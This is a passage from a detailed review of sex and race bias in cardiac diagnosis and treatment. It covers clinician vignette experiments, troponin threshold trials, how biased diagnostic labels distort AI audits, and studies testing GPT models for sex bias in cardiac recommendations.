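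Among clinicians in the networks, the share who chose the emergency department for the Black woman rose from 14% to 27%, while the share for the white man did not change significantly. Among clinicians who reconsidered alone, the share rose by 3 points for the Black woman and 1 point for the white man, both well within what chance could produce.

Centola and colleagues attribute the improvement to how people revise their estimates. The further off a clinician's first estimate was, the more they tended to change it. The more accurate clinicians therefore moved the group's estimates towards the right answer, and clinicians whose estimates improved were more likely to switch to the correct plan. The share of clinicians choosing the unsafe plan fell by 11.8 percentage points in the networks and by 1.6 points among clinicians working alone.

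The paper's conclusion that the networks removed the bias is too strong. It rests on a final difference between the two patients that was not statistically significant (P = 0.22), but the test compared only seven group averages with seven others and could easily have missed a gap of several points. The evidence is stronger that clinicians' choices for the Black woman improved, though nearly three-quarters of them still chose the wrong plan for her after the exchange.

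The same clinicians gave noticeably different advice about the same patient within about eight minutes, once they knew roughly what four colleagues thought of the risk. This makes it harder to choose a human baseline, because an AI system could be better than their first answers and worse than their last ones. Doctors in hospital often consult colleagues, while a doctor working alone in a small practice may not.

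### Sex and race in a single comparison

The study had only two patients, who differed in race as well as sex and were played by different actors, so nobody can tell how much of the 8-point gap came from the patient's sex. To separate sex from race, the researchers would also have needed a white woman and a Black man.

If Schulman's study had included only white men and Black women, it would have found a gap of 13 points, and a reader interested in women's care might have attributed all of it to sex. The full study found a 13-point gap between Black men and Black women and no gap between white men and white women. Centola's 8-point gap could likewise be due mostly to sex, due mostly to race, or specific to Black women.

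Centola and colleagues acknowledge that using one recording per patient was a practical limit of their study. They auditioned two Black women and four white men and chose the pair that seemed most comparable. This probably helped, but with only one actor per patient, researchers cannot check whether it did by reanalyzing the data.

### The same videos, with advice from GPT-4

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, used these two videos to study how doctors respond to AI advice. They recruited 50 doctors through Stanford University's email lists and randomly assigned 25 to watch the white man and 25 to watch the Black woman. The doctors took part by video call while a researcher watched. They knew that the study was about AI advice, but not that other doctors saw a different patient.

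Each doctor answered four multiple-choice questions. The first two, on triage and the patient's risk, came from the earlier study. The other two were about treatment, such as which drugs improve the outlook after an NSTEMI. At first, doctors could look things up but could not use a language model.

For the triage and risk questions, the researchers then showed every doctor the same prepared answer from GPT-4, the large language model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time. For the treatment questions, the doctors asked the chatbot their own questions. They could change their answer after each piece of advice.

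| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 |

The gains were calculated from unrounded scores. The advice helped both groups equally. Surprisingly, before the advice, doctors scored about 16 points higher with the Black woman than with the white man, whereas Centola and colleagues had found an 8-point gap in the other direction.

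Goh and colleagues offer two explanations. The doctors had a researcher on the call, and people may behave differently when they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). Alternatively, bias among doctors may vary from one study to the next. Being watched could plausibly make a gap disappear, but it less obviously explains a large gap in the opposite direction, unless the doctors took extra care with the Black woman.

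The scores suggest a more ordinary explanation. The 25 doctors in each group answered four questions each, giving 100 answers per group, so each percentage point is one answer. The doctors who saw the Black woman gave about 16 more correct answers. On the triage question, only six of all the doctors (12%) chose the emergency department at first. Even if all six had seen the Black woman, that question could account for only six of the 16 extra correct answers, so at least ten must have come from the questions on risk and treatment.

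A patient's sex or race seems unlikely to affect whether a doctor knows which drugs help after a heart attack. One group of 25 may have happened to include a few more doctors who knew. The reported P value for the difference between the groups was below 0.01, so a difference this large would be improbable by chance alone, but not impossible. The study had far too few correct answers on the triage question to confirm or refute the gap that Centola and colleagues had found there.

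### What the advice did to the gap

Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias. The scores match that conclusion, but the study was not a demanding test of bias because the prepared advice was identical for both patients. On the first two questions, a new gap could arise only if doctors trusted the advice more for one patient than for the other.

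The advice also left the gap between the groups nearly unchanged, at 16 points before the doctors saw it and 15 points after. If the scores had been better for the white man, many readers would describe the same result as a bias that persisted despite AI assistance. Centola, who worked on both studies, says in Reissman's university news article, *Generative AI Can Help Doctors Diagnose Patients*, that nobody knows what would have happened if the doctors had been more biased to begin with.

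GPT-4 also had an easier task than the doctors. It could not view the electrocardiogram at that time, so the researchers described the abnormality to it in words. The doctors had to read the image, and some seem to have missed the abnormality. Goh and colleagues think this mattered little, because the patient's risk score is moderate with or without it. Their reasoning holds for the risk category but is less convincing for the doctors' choices, since a doctor who overlooks the abnormality may feel reassured and never calculate a score.

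The AI's advice also changed over time. Repeated questions up to August 2023 produced similar advice, and the researchers saw no change when they stated the patient's race or sex. By May 2024, newer versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. The study had counted that answer, which 62% of the doctors gave at first, as wrong. A repeat of the trial with the newer advice might therefore have found a smaller improvement even if the doctors had not changed.

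### From videos to paired tests

These experiments are the closest human counterpart to a paired test of an AI system. In both, the tester keeps the case fixed and changes the patient's sex. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes one such AI test, in which each written case served as its own control while the patient's race and sex varied.

These experiments do not exactly match an AI audit. A doctor who saw the same case twice, once with a male patient and once with a female patient, would guess what the study was about, so researchers show each doctor one version and compare groups of doctors. Differences in skill and caution between the doctors add noise. A tester can give an AI system both versions in separate sessions and repeat each many times. The human figure is therefore usually much less precise than the AI figure. Schulman's sex gap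 of 5.9 points, for example, came from 720 doctors and has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 1 to 11 points.

When testing an AI system that reads text, a tester can change "man" to "woman" and leave the rest alone, whereas an actor brings an accent, an expression and a manner along with the sex. Written cases given to doctors are a closer match to these AI tests in this respect. Guethoff, Kraft and colleagues (2024; *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms*) studied surgeons using an online case about a patient with a heart attack after an operation, and randomly varied the patient's sex. In 205 completed surveys, respondents recognized the heart attack in 55.6% of the male versions and 32.0% of the female ones. They also started cardiac tests more often for the man (94% against 76%).

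That gap in recognition is four times as large as Schulman's. Putting the results side by side shows how much they vary.

| Experiment | What the percentages count | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman, all patients | Referral for catheterization | 90.6% | 84.7% | 5.9 |
| Schulman, white patients | Referral for catheterization | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| Schulman, Black patients | Referral for catheterization | 91% | 78% | 13 |
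| Centola (white man, Black woman) | Emergency department, first answer | 22% | 14% | 8 |
| Guethoff | Heart attack recognized | 55.6% | 32.0% | 23.6 |
| Goh (white man, Black woman) | Correct answers before AI advice | 47% | 63% | −16 |

Some of this variation is expected, because the doctors and the questions differed between experiments. Surgeons who must think of a heart attack themselves can differ more than family doctors who have just seen an abnormal stress test. But Centola and Goh both used the same recordings, with different doctors and a different mix of questions, and still found gaps in opposite directions. An auditor could pick a row from this table to make almost any AI system look better or worse than doctors.

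More cases and more actors would help, but they don't guarantee a clear answer. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an experiment on race in which researchers filmed each of four emergency cases with a white, a Black and a Hispanic actor. The 191 nurses made 721 judgments. They gave too low a priority to 18% of the white patients, 22% of the Black patients and 24% of the Hispanic patients, differences that could easily be chance (P = 0.48). After adjustment, the odds of getting too low a priority were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic patients as for white patients, a barely statistically significant difference (confidence interval 1.002 to 2.82).

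## Troponin thresholds and heart attacks missed in women

In the video experiments, doctors saw the same test results whether the patient was a man or a woman, but the same troponin result can mean different things in the two sexes. On average, women have less heart muscle than men, and healthy women have less troponin in their blood than healthy men, so a hospital that uses a single threshold will miss more heart attacks in women.

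The hospital's records will then contain the same error. Developers and auditors often use recorded diagnoses as labels, so the threshold can bias both the model and the audit.

### How laboratories set the threshold

For many tests, researchers choose the threshold that best separates sick people from healthy ones. They can't do this for troponin because doctors have no gold standard for a heart attack that is independent of troponin. Laboratories therefore rely on the 99th percentile in healthy people, as Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, the international criteria for diagnosing a heart attack.

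Most blood tests use the 97.5th percentile as the upper limit of normal. The higher limit for troponin reduces false alarms, since many other illnesses also raise troponin levels. Even a raised and changing level is not enough to diagnose a heart attack without other evidence, such as symptoms or ECG changes.

The threshold depends on which healthy people the laboratory measures. For a sensitive test made by Abbott, Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) report in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* that the 99th percentile was 34 nanograms per litre (ng/L) in men, 16 in women and 26 in both sexes together. If a hospital uses 26 for everyone, troponin counts as raised at 1.6 times the normal limit for women and about three-quarters of the normal limit for men.

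The same troponin level is also associated with different risks in women and men. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* describes a study of 19,501 people that used another troponin test. The hazard ratio for a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death at 10 ng/L, compared with the lowest measurable levels, was 9.7 in women and 5.6 in men.

Some troponin tests have a smaller difference between the limits for men and women. *Cardiac Biomarkers and the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction in Women* lists one with limits of 36 ng/L for men and 30 ng/L for women. *Sex Differences in Myocardial Injury* used 39 ng/L for both sexes, on the grounds that its test could not reliably measure the difference and that a single limit has little effect on accuracy. The first reason is fair for an older test, but the second depends on which diagnoses count as correct.

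*The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (Zaman, Makarious and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2018 definition recommended sex-specific troponin limits but did not require them. The 2026 definition makes them part of the criteria.

In a paired test, the right answer can therefore differ between the male and female versions of a case. If troponin on the Abbott test rises from 5 to 20 ng/L, the woman has heart muscle injury under the 2026 definition and the man does not. Whether the answer differs also depends on the stage of care. Mills and colleagues note that the rapid European pathways for deciding who can safely go home use the same thresholds for both sexes.

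### Edinburgh, 2012

Shah and colleagues studied 1,126 consecutive patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, 504 of them women. The laboratory measured troponin with two tests, but doctors saw only the result of the older one. Its threshold for a positive result was 50 ng/L for both men and women because the test was imprecise at lower levels. That threshold is about three times the upper limit of normal for women and 1.5 times the limit for men.

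Two cardiologists then reviewed all the clinical information and decided which patients had suffered a type 1 heart attack, the usual kind, which starts with a sudden problem in a coronary artery. They first classified the patients using the older test's results, then reclassified them using the sensitive test's results.

| Test and threshold | Women diagnosed | Men diagnosed | Sex gap (points) |
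|---|---|---|---|
| Older test, 50 ng/L for both | 55 (11%) | 117 (19%) | 8 |
| Sensitive test, 26 ng/L for both | 80 (16%) | 142 (23%) | 7 |
| Sensitive test, 16 for women and 34 for men | 111 (22%) | 131 (21%) | −1 |

The better test alone hardly narrowed the gap, because it added 25 diagnoses in women and 25 in men. Using separate thresholds for women and men then added 31 diagnoses in women and removed 11 in men. Together, the two changes raised the number of women diagnosed from 55 to 111, and the number of men from 117 to 131.

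The cardiologists reclassified the 56 women based on troponin, which makes it hard to check whether they really had heart attacks. Shah and colleagues therefore looked at evidence that did not depend on the blood test, such as age, chest pain, ECG changes and later outcomes. On these measures, the 56 women resembled the women already diagnosed. Within a year, 25% of the 56 women had died or had another heart attack, compared with 24% of the women already diagnosed and 4% of the women without a heart attack.

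So a troponin level of 17 to 49 ng/L seems dangerous in a woman with suspected heart disease. The evidence that a coronary artery was the cause is weaker, because only one of the 56 women had an angiogram. Older and chronically ill people also have higher troponin and die more often, but after adjustment for age, kidney function and diabetes, the 56 women's odds of death or another heart attack were still 6.0 times those of women without a heart attack (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 14.4). That estimate rests on only 14 events among the 56.

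### Treatment of the women already diagnosed

The older test had told doctors about 55 of the women and 117 of the men. Their treatment still differed widely.

| Care | Women | Men | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to a cardiologist | 80% | 95% | 15 |
| Coronary angiography | 47% | 74% | 27 |
| PCI | 29% | 64% | 35 |
| Statin at discharge | 60% | 85% | 25 |

Age could explain some of this, since women with an acute coronary syndrome averaged 75 years and men 67. Shah and colleagues report that the differences persisted when they divided the patients by age, but do not give the figures. Women also had fewer PCIs per angiogram than men, unlike in the Dutch and New York shock data. There were 16 PCIs for 26 angiograms in women (62%) and 75 for 87 in men (86%). More of the women had normal arteries (14% against 5%), which accounts for part of that gap.

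The 56 newly identified women received even less care. Doctors referred 20% of them to a cardiologist and sent 2% for angiography. But those doctors had seen a laboratory result below the threshold, so the low rates are not evidence of prejudice. If an auditor used the newer diagnoses to calculate how often doctors treated women with heart attacks, the result would mix the doctors' decisions with the effect of the threshold.

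Favaro (2026), in *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms*, describes Karen Humphrey, who went to hospital at 47 with squeezing chest pain that spread down her arm. Doctors said her troponin was too low for a heart attack. She insisted on more tests, and an angiogram found a 90% blockage. Favaro does not give the troponin values, so it is unclear from her story whether a lower threshold for women would have changed the diagnosis.

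### Ten Scottish hospitals

If missed diagnoses were the main reason for women's undertreatment, better diagnosis should have narrowed the gap. The High-STEACS randomized trial let researchers check this in 48,282 patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome. In this stepped-wedge trial, ten hospitals started with the older test and switched at randomly chosen times to the sensitive test, with limits of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men. The laboratories ran both tests throughout, so the researchers could identify patients with heart muscle injury by the same rule before and after the switch.

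Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) analysed the results by sex in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. The new test and thresholds identified injury in 1,470 more women and 301 more men. The share of patients identified with injury rose from 16% to 22% in women and from 20% to 21% in men.

| Care of patients with heart muscle injury | Women, before and after | Men, before and after | Sex gap, before and after (points) |
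|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary angiography | 18%, 26% | 38%, 46% | 20, 20 |
| Revascularization | 10%, 15% | 26%, 34% | 16, 19 |
| New statin prescription | 11%, 16% | 22%, 26% | 11, 10 |

Treatment increased in both sexes, and the gap between them remained. The new thresholds cannot explain all of the increase in men. Only 6% of the men with injury had a result that the older test would have missed, so even if all of them had gone from no angiogram to an angiogram, that could not produce a rise of 8 percentage points. Patients after the switch also seem to have had more serious heart attacks, since ST elevation rose from 12% to 18% of the men and from 6% to 10% of the women with ECG data. This probably explains some of the increase in women too, so the new thresholds probably don't account for all of it.

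Part of the remaining gap may reflect appropriate care. The trial's experts attributed the injury to a type 1 heart attack in 46% of the women and 64% of the men for whom they could agree on a diagnosis. The others had another illness that deprived the heart of oxygen, or damage unrelated to its blood supply, and a stent often doesn't help such patients. But when Lee and colleagues looked only at type 1 heart attacks after the switch, 53% of women and 73% of men had angiography, again a gap of 20 points.

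Outcomes did not clearly improve either. Among women with injury, 18% had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year before the switch, compared with 17% afterwards (adjusted hazard ratio 1.11, 0.92 to 1.33). In men, the share fell from 18% to 15% (0.85, 0.71 to 1.01).

The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The newly identified women made up 29% of all women with injury, and 13% of them had one of these events within a year. If the diagnosis had prevented a quarter of those events, the rate among all women with injury would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

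Lee and colleagues think there was no improvement mainly because few of the newly identified women received treatment. Revascularization was associated with much lower odds of later events in men (odds ratio 0.51) but not clearly in women (0.90, 0.68 to 1.17). Doctors chose whom to treat, though, so these ratios do not show how well the procedure works. In TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, outside commentator Hayes argued that hospitals need a plan for acting on the extra results.

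*Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* reports a similar result among 12,489 patients in a Swedish registry. Sex-specific limits increased heart attack diagnoses by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, with no clear effect on outcomes (hazard ratio 0.91, 0.80 to 1.03). The increase in men is surprising because the male limit is higher than the shared one. Perhaps the hospitals had previously used higher cutoffs for everyone, as Edinburgh did.

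### Trials of the threshold alone

The Scottish hospitals changed the test and the thresholds at the same time, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. In *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*, Rubini Giménez, Koechlin and colleagues say it is unclear whether separate limits for women and men make diagnosis more equal than one shared limit does.

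The CODE-MI trial tests whether a lower troponin limit for women changes their diagnoses, treatment and outcomes. Zhao, Izadnegahdar and colleagues (2020), in *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin*, describe a stepped-wedge design in which 30 Canadian hospitals using a high-sensitivity test switch from one limit for both sexes to a lower limit for women. The trial excludes STEMI, according to its entry on Syfrah. In February 2026, Veeva's *hs-cTn Optimizing the Diagnosis of Acute Myocardial Infarction/Injury in Women* listed the trial as active but no longer recruiting, so its results could not yet show whether the lower limit makes a difference.

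In Denmark, the DANSPOT trial is testing separate troponin limits for men and women, based on Danish blood donors, at all 22 hospital laboratories. Veeva's *A study of population and sex specific troponin cutoffs* mentions possible overdiagnosis in men as a reason for the trial. A higher limit for men could also miss real heart attacks, but the High-STEACS results are fairly reassuring. Among patients below the limit for their own sex, 3% of men and 2% of women had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year.

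### A model that learns the old diagnoses

The Edinburgh counts show what would happen if an AI system learned to reproduce the older diagnoses perfectly. The calculation covers 448 women and 582 men and excludes patients whose heart damage had another cause.

| How an auditor scores the model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks found, by the older diagnoses | 55 of 55 (100%) | 117 of 117 (100%) |
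| Heart attacks found, by the newer standard | 55 of 111 (50%) | 117 of 131 (89%) |
| Patients cleared who had a heart attack, by the newer standard | 56 of 393 (14%) | 14 of 465 (3%) |
| All patients classified correctly, by the newer standard | 88% | 98% |

An auditor with only the older labels would conclude that the model makes no errors and treats women and men equally. By the newer standard, the model misses half of the heart attacks in women and about a tenth of those in men. Overall accuracy (last row) makes the problem look smaller because most patients in both groups had no heart attack.

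The older labels would also penalize a better model. If a model found all 111 women and all 131 men, an auditor using those labels would count 56 of the women (half) and 14 of the men (11%) as false alarms. A developer who adjusted the model to reduce these apparent false alarms would make it miss heart attacks in women again.

More data of the same kind would not solve this, since every new record would have the same error. Removing the patient's sex from the model's inputs would not help either, because the model could still learn the rule "positive from 50 ng/L" and would find it harder to learn separate limits for women and men.

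In High-STEACS the error was smaller. The older test found 1,609 of the 2,010 type 1 heart attacks in women (80%) and 2,904 of the 3,018 in men (96%). Seven of the ten hospitals had used a threshold of 40 ng/L instead of 50, so they had missed fewer heart attacks. Among the newly identified women for whom the experts reached a diagnosis, they also judged that only 32% had had a type 1 heart attack. The bias in a set of labels therefore depends on the hospital's test, its threshold and who reviewed the diagnoses, and an auditor should find out all three.

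Many datasets take the diagnosis from the hospital discharge record without expert review, as researchers did when they scored GPT-4o. *Application of the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction in Clinical Practice* compares such records with expert diagnoses in Scotland and Sweden. Even the experts used different troponin limits, with separate ones for women and men in Scotland and a single limit on a different test in Sweden, so a woman with the same injury could have a different label in each country.

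The 2026 definition will change the labels again. It moves heart attacks caused by tears in the wall of a coronary artery, which disproportionately affect women, from type 2 to a group called primary heart attacks, which also includes those caused by clots. A dataset that includes only the old type 1 leaves out women with these tears. As hospitals adopt the new definition, primary heart attacks in women may appear to increase only because the classification has changed.

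### Patients nobody tested

Both Scottish studies included only patients whose doctor suspected an acute coronary syndrome and ordered a troponin test. If a doctor puts a woman's chest pain down to anxiety and orders no test, her record will show no heart attack, whatever the threshold.

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men have heart attacks, and that doctors give a perfect test to 80 of the women and 95 of the men. The records then list 80 heart attacks in women and 95 in men. A model that finds exactly those patients scores 100% for both sexes against these records but misses 20 women and 5 men. More generally, if a developer counts untested patients as healthy, those who had heart attacks are mislabeled, while dropping untested patients means the model learns only from people whom doctors already considered worth testing.

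Expert review does not fully solve this problem. Lee and colleagues warn that their experts may have underdiagnosed type 1 heart attacks in women, because women had angiography about half as often as men, which left the experts with less evidence.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model on emergency patients whom doctors had tested for blocked arteries, then used it to estimate the risk of untested patients. A high estimate did not prove that the doctor was wrong, since the doctor might have noticed something that was not in the record, so the researchers checked what happened to the patients later.

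Untested patients with a high estimated risk went on to have serious heart problems, and some died, which suggests that doctors were often wrong not to test them. Doctors also tested many low-risk patients who did not benefit. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared emergency shifts when doctors tested more patients with shifts when they tested fewer. Patients do not choose their shift, so this comparison is closer to an experiment, and it supported the same conclusions.

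Their study was about doctors' errors in general, but an auditor could use its method to compare the sexes. The auditor would compare women and men who had the same estimated risk and whom doctors sent home untested. If the women later had heart attacks more often than the men, that would suggest doctors had tested too few women.

It makes sense to look at both later heart attacks and deaths as outcomes. A later heart attack also needs a diagnosis, so a hospital with a single high troponin threshold could miss the same woman twice. Recording a death does not depend on troponin, but deaths are rarer and have many other causes, especially in older patients.

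### A risk score checked against expert diagnoses

Any fixed threshold leaves out most of what doctors know about a patient. Mills and colleagues say that age matters as much as sex. Among patients with a possible heart attack, one in three of those over 75 has raised troponin, compared with one in 20 of those under 50. But no test has regulatory approval for age-adjusted limits.

*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a score called CoDE-ACS that takes such differences into account. The score combines troponin with features such as age, sex and time since the pain began to give a probability of a heart attack from 0 to 100. The researchers trained it on 10,038 patients, 48% of them women, and tested it on 10,286 patients from seven other groups, 35% of them women. They compared its results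 with expert-reviewed diagnoses.

The score had an area under the curve of 0.953 out of 1 and performed well in both women and men. At the first blood test, it put 61% of patients in the low-probability group, compared with 27% for fixed thresholds, and it was about as reliable as those thresholds when it ruled out a heart attack.

This is a better test than comparing a model with discharge records, because experts reviewed the diagnoses. But it is not an independent test, and some agreement is inevitable, because the experts used troponin to make the diagnoses and CoDE-ACS uses it to predict them.

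A model can also have a good area under the curve in each sex and still miss more heart attacks in one than in the other. The area under the curve measures only whether patients with a heart attack score higher than patients without one. If a model scored women with heart attacks between 20 and 40 and women without them below 10, its area under the curve in women would be perfect, but a hospital that investigated only patients scoring above 50 would miss all of those heart attacks. An auditor should therefore count missed heart attacks separately in women and men at the cutoff the hospital uses.

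## Tests of GPT models on cardiac cases

CoDE-ACS only calculates the probability of a heart attack, whereas a large language model can read a description of a patient and recommend an angiogram or list the most likely diagnoses. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers in California, Lausanne and New York tested whether OpenAI's GPT models give different recommendations or diagnoses for women and men with heart disease. All three teams linked the differences they found to bias among doctors, but none gave the same cases to doctors.

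### One description, 200 answers

*ChatGPT Exhibits Gender and Racial Biases in Acute Coronary Syndrome Management* (Zhang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on three short descriptions of a 65-year-old with chest pain. The STEMI patient had ST elevation and raised troponin, and the NSTEMI patient had ST depression and raised troponin. The patient with unstable angina had three days of chest pain at rest, normal troponin and no ST changes. The researchers described each patient as "female" or "male", or left the sex out, and asked each treatment question 200 times per version.

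They then repeated the test, telling the model to explain its reasoning before answering. The table gives the share of answers that recommended each test or drug.

| Case and recommendation | Women | Men | Sex gap (points) | Women, explanation first | Men, explanation first | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEMI and NSTEMI: angiography or stress test | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
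| Unstable angina: angiography or stress test | 60.5% | 95.5% | 35 | 67.5% | 66.5% | −1 |
| STEMI: high-dose statin | 26% | 59% | 33 | 73.5% | 77.5% | 4 |
| NSTEMI: high-dose statin | 93.5% | 99% | 5.5 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Unstable angina: high-dose statin | 34% | 67.5% | 33.5 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17 |
| Unstable angina: beta-blocker | 84.5% | 95.5% | 11 | 42.5% | 47.5% | 5 |

The article's main result is that, across all three cases, the model recommended angiography or stress testing 88.3% of the time for women and 99.2% for men. (The counts for the separate cases give slightly lower rates, 86.8% and 98.5%.) The whole gap comes from the unstable angina case, since the model recommended a test every time for both sexes in the two heart attack cases. When the description of the unstable angina case gave no sex, the model recommended a test 83% of the time, so "female" lowered the rate and "male"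 raised it.

The 35-point gap is hard to defend on medical grounds. A woman with normal troponin and an ECG without ST changes is less likely than a similar man to have an obstructed artery, which might be a reason to choose a stress test over an angiogram, but the measure counts both tests. The gap therefore comes from choosing the only other option the researchers offered, treatment with drugs alone, for many more of the women than the men.

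Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's bias grows when guidelines leave more to judgement. The results for testing fit that idea, but those for statins do not. The gap between the sexes in high-dose statin recommendations was as large in STEMI as in unstable angina, although the researchers treat the high dose as the recommended treatment for both sexes. ChatGPT 3.5 also did poorly on this question, recommending the high dose to only 59% of the men with a STEMI.

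Asking 200 times makes the percentages precise, but only for that description. Schulman's study had a similar limit, because more doctors could not make up for its small number of actors. A different age, or "chest pressure" instead of "chest pain", might produce a much larger or smaller gap, and one unstable angina case is not enough to tell which.

The published results also break down sex and race separately. When the description left out the patient's sex, the model recommended a test for 86.5% of white patients and 37.5% of Black patients with unstable angina. These figures don't show what it would have recommended for Black women, who accounted for the entire sex gap in Schulman's experiment.

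### Closing the gap by testing fewer men

Asking the model to explain first removed the gap in testing for unstable angina, as the women's rate rose by 7 points and the men's fell by 29. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to more answers that advised consulting a specialist. Beta-blocker recommendations for unstable angina fell by roughly half for both sexes, which narrowed the gap in those recommendations.

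If the higher rates were right, the men got worse advice in both cases, and the women also got worse advice on beta-blockers. An auditor who checked only whether men and women were treated equally would still record both cases as improvements. Only the statin results in STEMI clearly improved for both sexes, with the women's rate rising from 26% to 73.5%.

Explanations also produced a new sex gap in nitroglycerin recommendations for NSTEMI. Without them, the model recommended the drug for 1% of women and 2% of men, compared with 26% of women and 37.5% of men with them. The size of a model's sex gap therefore depends partly on how the tester asks the question, so a result from one style of question may not apply to a product that uses another.

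### Two patients and no tie

In *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk* (2024), Achtari, Salihu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of patients. Each prompt described a woman and a man with no cardiovascular risk factors who had had the same type of chest pain for a year. The model had to choose which of them was more likely to have obstructive coronary disease.

The researchers chose ages that put the two patients' pretest probabilities within 5 percentage points of each other in the 2019 European guideline. Since the guideline gives women a lower probability than men of the same age, the women had to be older. For atypical angina, for example, the table that Bing and colleagues reproduce gives 11% for a woman in her sixties and 10% for a man in his forties. The women in the test averaged 65.8 years and the men 52.8.

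In the five pairs with no other illness, GPT-4 chose the woman every time and cited her greater age as a decisive reason. The researchers then added one of five psychiatric diagnoses, such as generalized anxiety disorder or schizophrenia, to each pair. In these 25 cases, the model chose the woman 11 times and the man 14 times.

The best answer to nearly all of these questions would have been that the risks were about equal, but the prompt offered only two options. A forced choice hides the size of a difference. A model that put the woman's risk at 11% and the man's at 10% would choose the woman every time, and so would a model that put them at 40% and 10%. The researchers could have avoided this by asking for each patient's probability separately.

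A model that always picked the older patient would give the same five answers in favour of the women, so those answers do not show a bias against men. The 14 answers in favour of the men do not show that the model underestimated women's risk either, because an even split is about what one would expect when neither patient is clearly at higher risk. The change does need explaining, since the guideline's table takes no account of psychiatric diagnoses.

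Achtari and colleagues offer two explanations: stigma against mental illness and a tendency to attribute women's pain to psychological causes. Stigma alone should lower the estimate for both patients. For the results to shift towards the men, the diagnosis would have to lower the estimate more for women than for men, or make the model rely less on age.

Age changed along with sex, so this was not a paired test. To isolate the effect of sex, the researchers would have needed to repeat the same pairs with the ages swapped, or present each patient alone, once as male and once as female.

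### What 30 single answers can show

The 11 choices out of 25 come to 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 65%. For the five plain pairs, the interval is 48% to 100%. Fisher's exact test for a difference between the two groups gives a P value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence of a change. The evidence is weaker still because the test treats the 25 cases as independent, when they are the same five pairs used five times each.

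GPT-4 also answered each question only once, which matters because its answers can change between sessions. In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) gave the September 2023 version the same 10,000 simulated patients in five separate sessions and asked it to score their risk. The patients varied on the seven items of the TIMI score, a standard scale that gives one point for each item. For being 65 or older, the model added 0.7 points out of 7 in one session and 1.4 in another. If the weight GPT-4 puts on age can double between sessions, its choice between an older woman and a younger man could easily change too.

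Achtari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this variation, but they count the single answers as a strength because doctors would ask only once. That may be how each doctor would use the model, but a tester has to ask many times to know what doctors in general will be told.

The order of the options may also have affected the choices. The researchers' printed example lists the woman as option a. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT models tended to pick the first option in four-option questions. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), GPT-4's score on one set of questions ranged from 79.1% to 94.3% depending on the order of the answers. If every prompt listed the woman first, a preference for option a could by itself explain the five choices of the woman in the plain pairs, though not the later shift towards the men.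 Listing the man first in half of the prompts would have shown whether the order affected the choices.

Newer models still have this weakness to some extent. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also measured it in GPT-5.2, and found that telling models to think step by step reduced it in almost all of those tested.

Chan and Kwek (2025) ran a small follow-up with a similar design, reported in *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*. They collected three answers per prompt from a model they call ChatGPT 4.0 mini. The model rated men at higher cardiovascular risk than women in most of the neutral prompts, but rated the sexes equally when the prompt included depression. This shift seems to run opposite to the one in the Lausanne study, where psychiatric diagnoses moved the answers towards men. Both studies collected so few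 answers that both shifts could be due to wording or chance.

### Invented patients

Krieger, Hameed and colleagues reported their tests in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias* (*European Heart Journal – Digital Health*, 2025). They first asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to invent patients, as a teacher might for medical students. For each of 15 cardiovascular conditions, they ran ten wordings of the request 100 times each, which gave 1,000 patients per condition from each model. They then compared the patients' sex with national US data.

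GPT-4 generated too many male patients in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. Men made up 90% of its heart failure patients and 88% of its patients with high blood pressure, although they are about half of real patients with each condition. GPT-4o generated too many men in 11 conditions and too many women in the other four. For heart attacks, 93% of its patients were men, compared with about 61% in the national data.

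Some of this may come from asking for one patient at a time. If 61% of heart attack patients are men, a model that picks the more common sex each time will produce nearly all men, even if it would state the 61% correctly when asked. That cannot explain the results for heart failure or high blood pressure, where neither sex is clearly more common.

If hospitals miss more heart attacks in women than in men, the true male share is below 61% and GPT-4o's share is even further from it. The test does not measure how the model would advise a real woman with chest pain.

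### Fifty hospital notes

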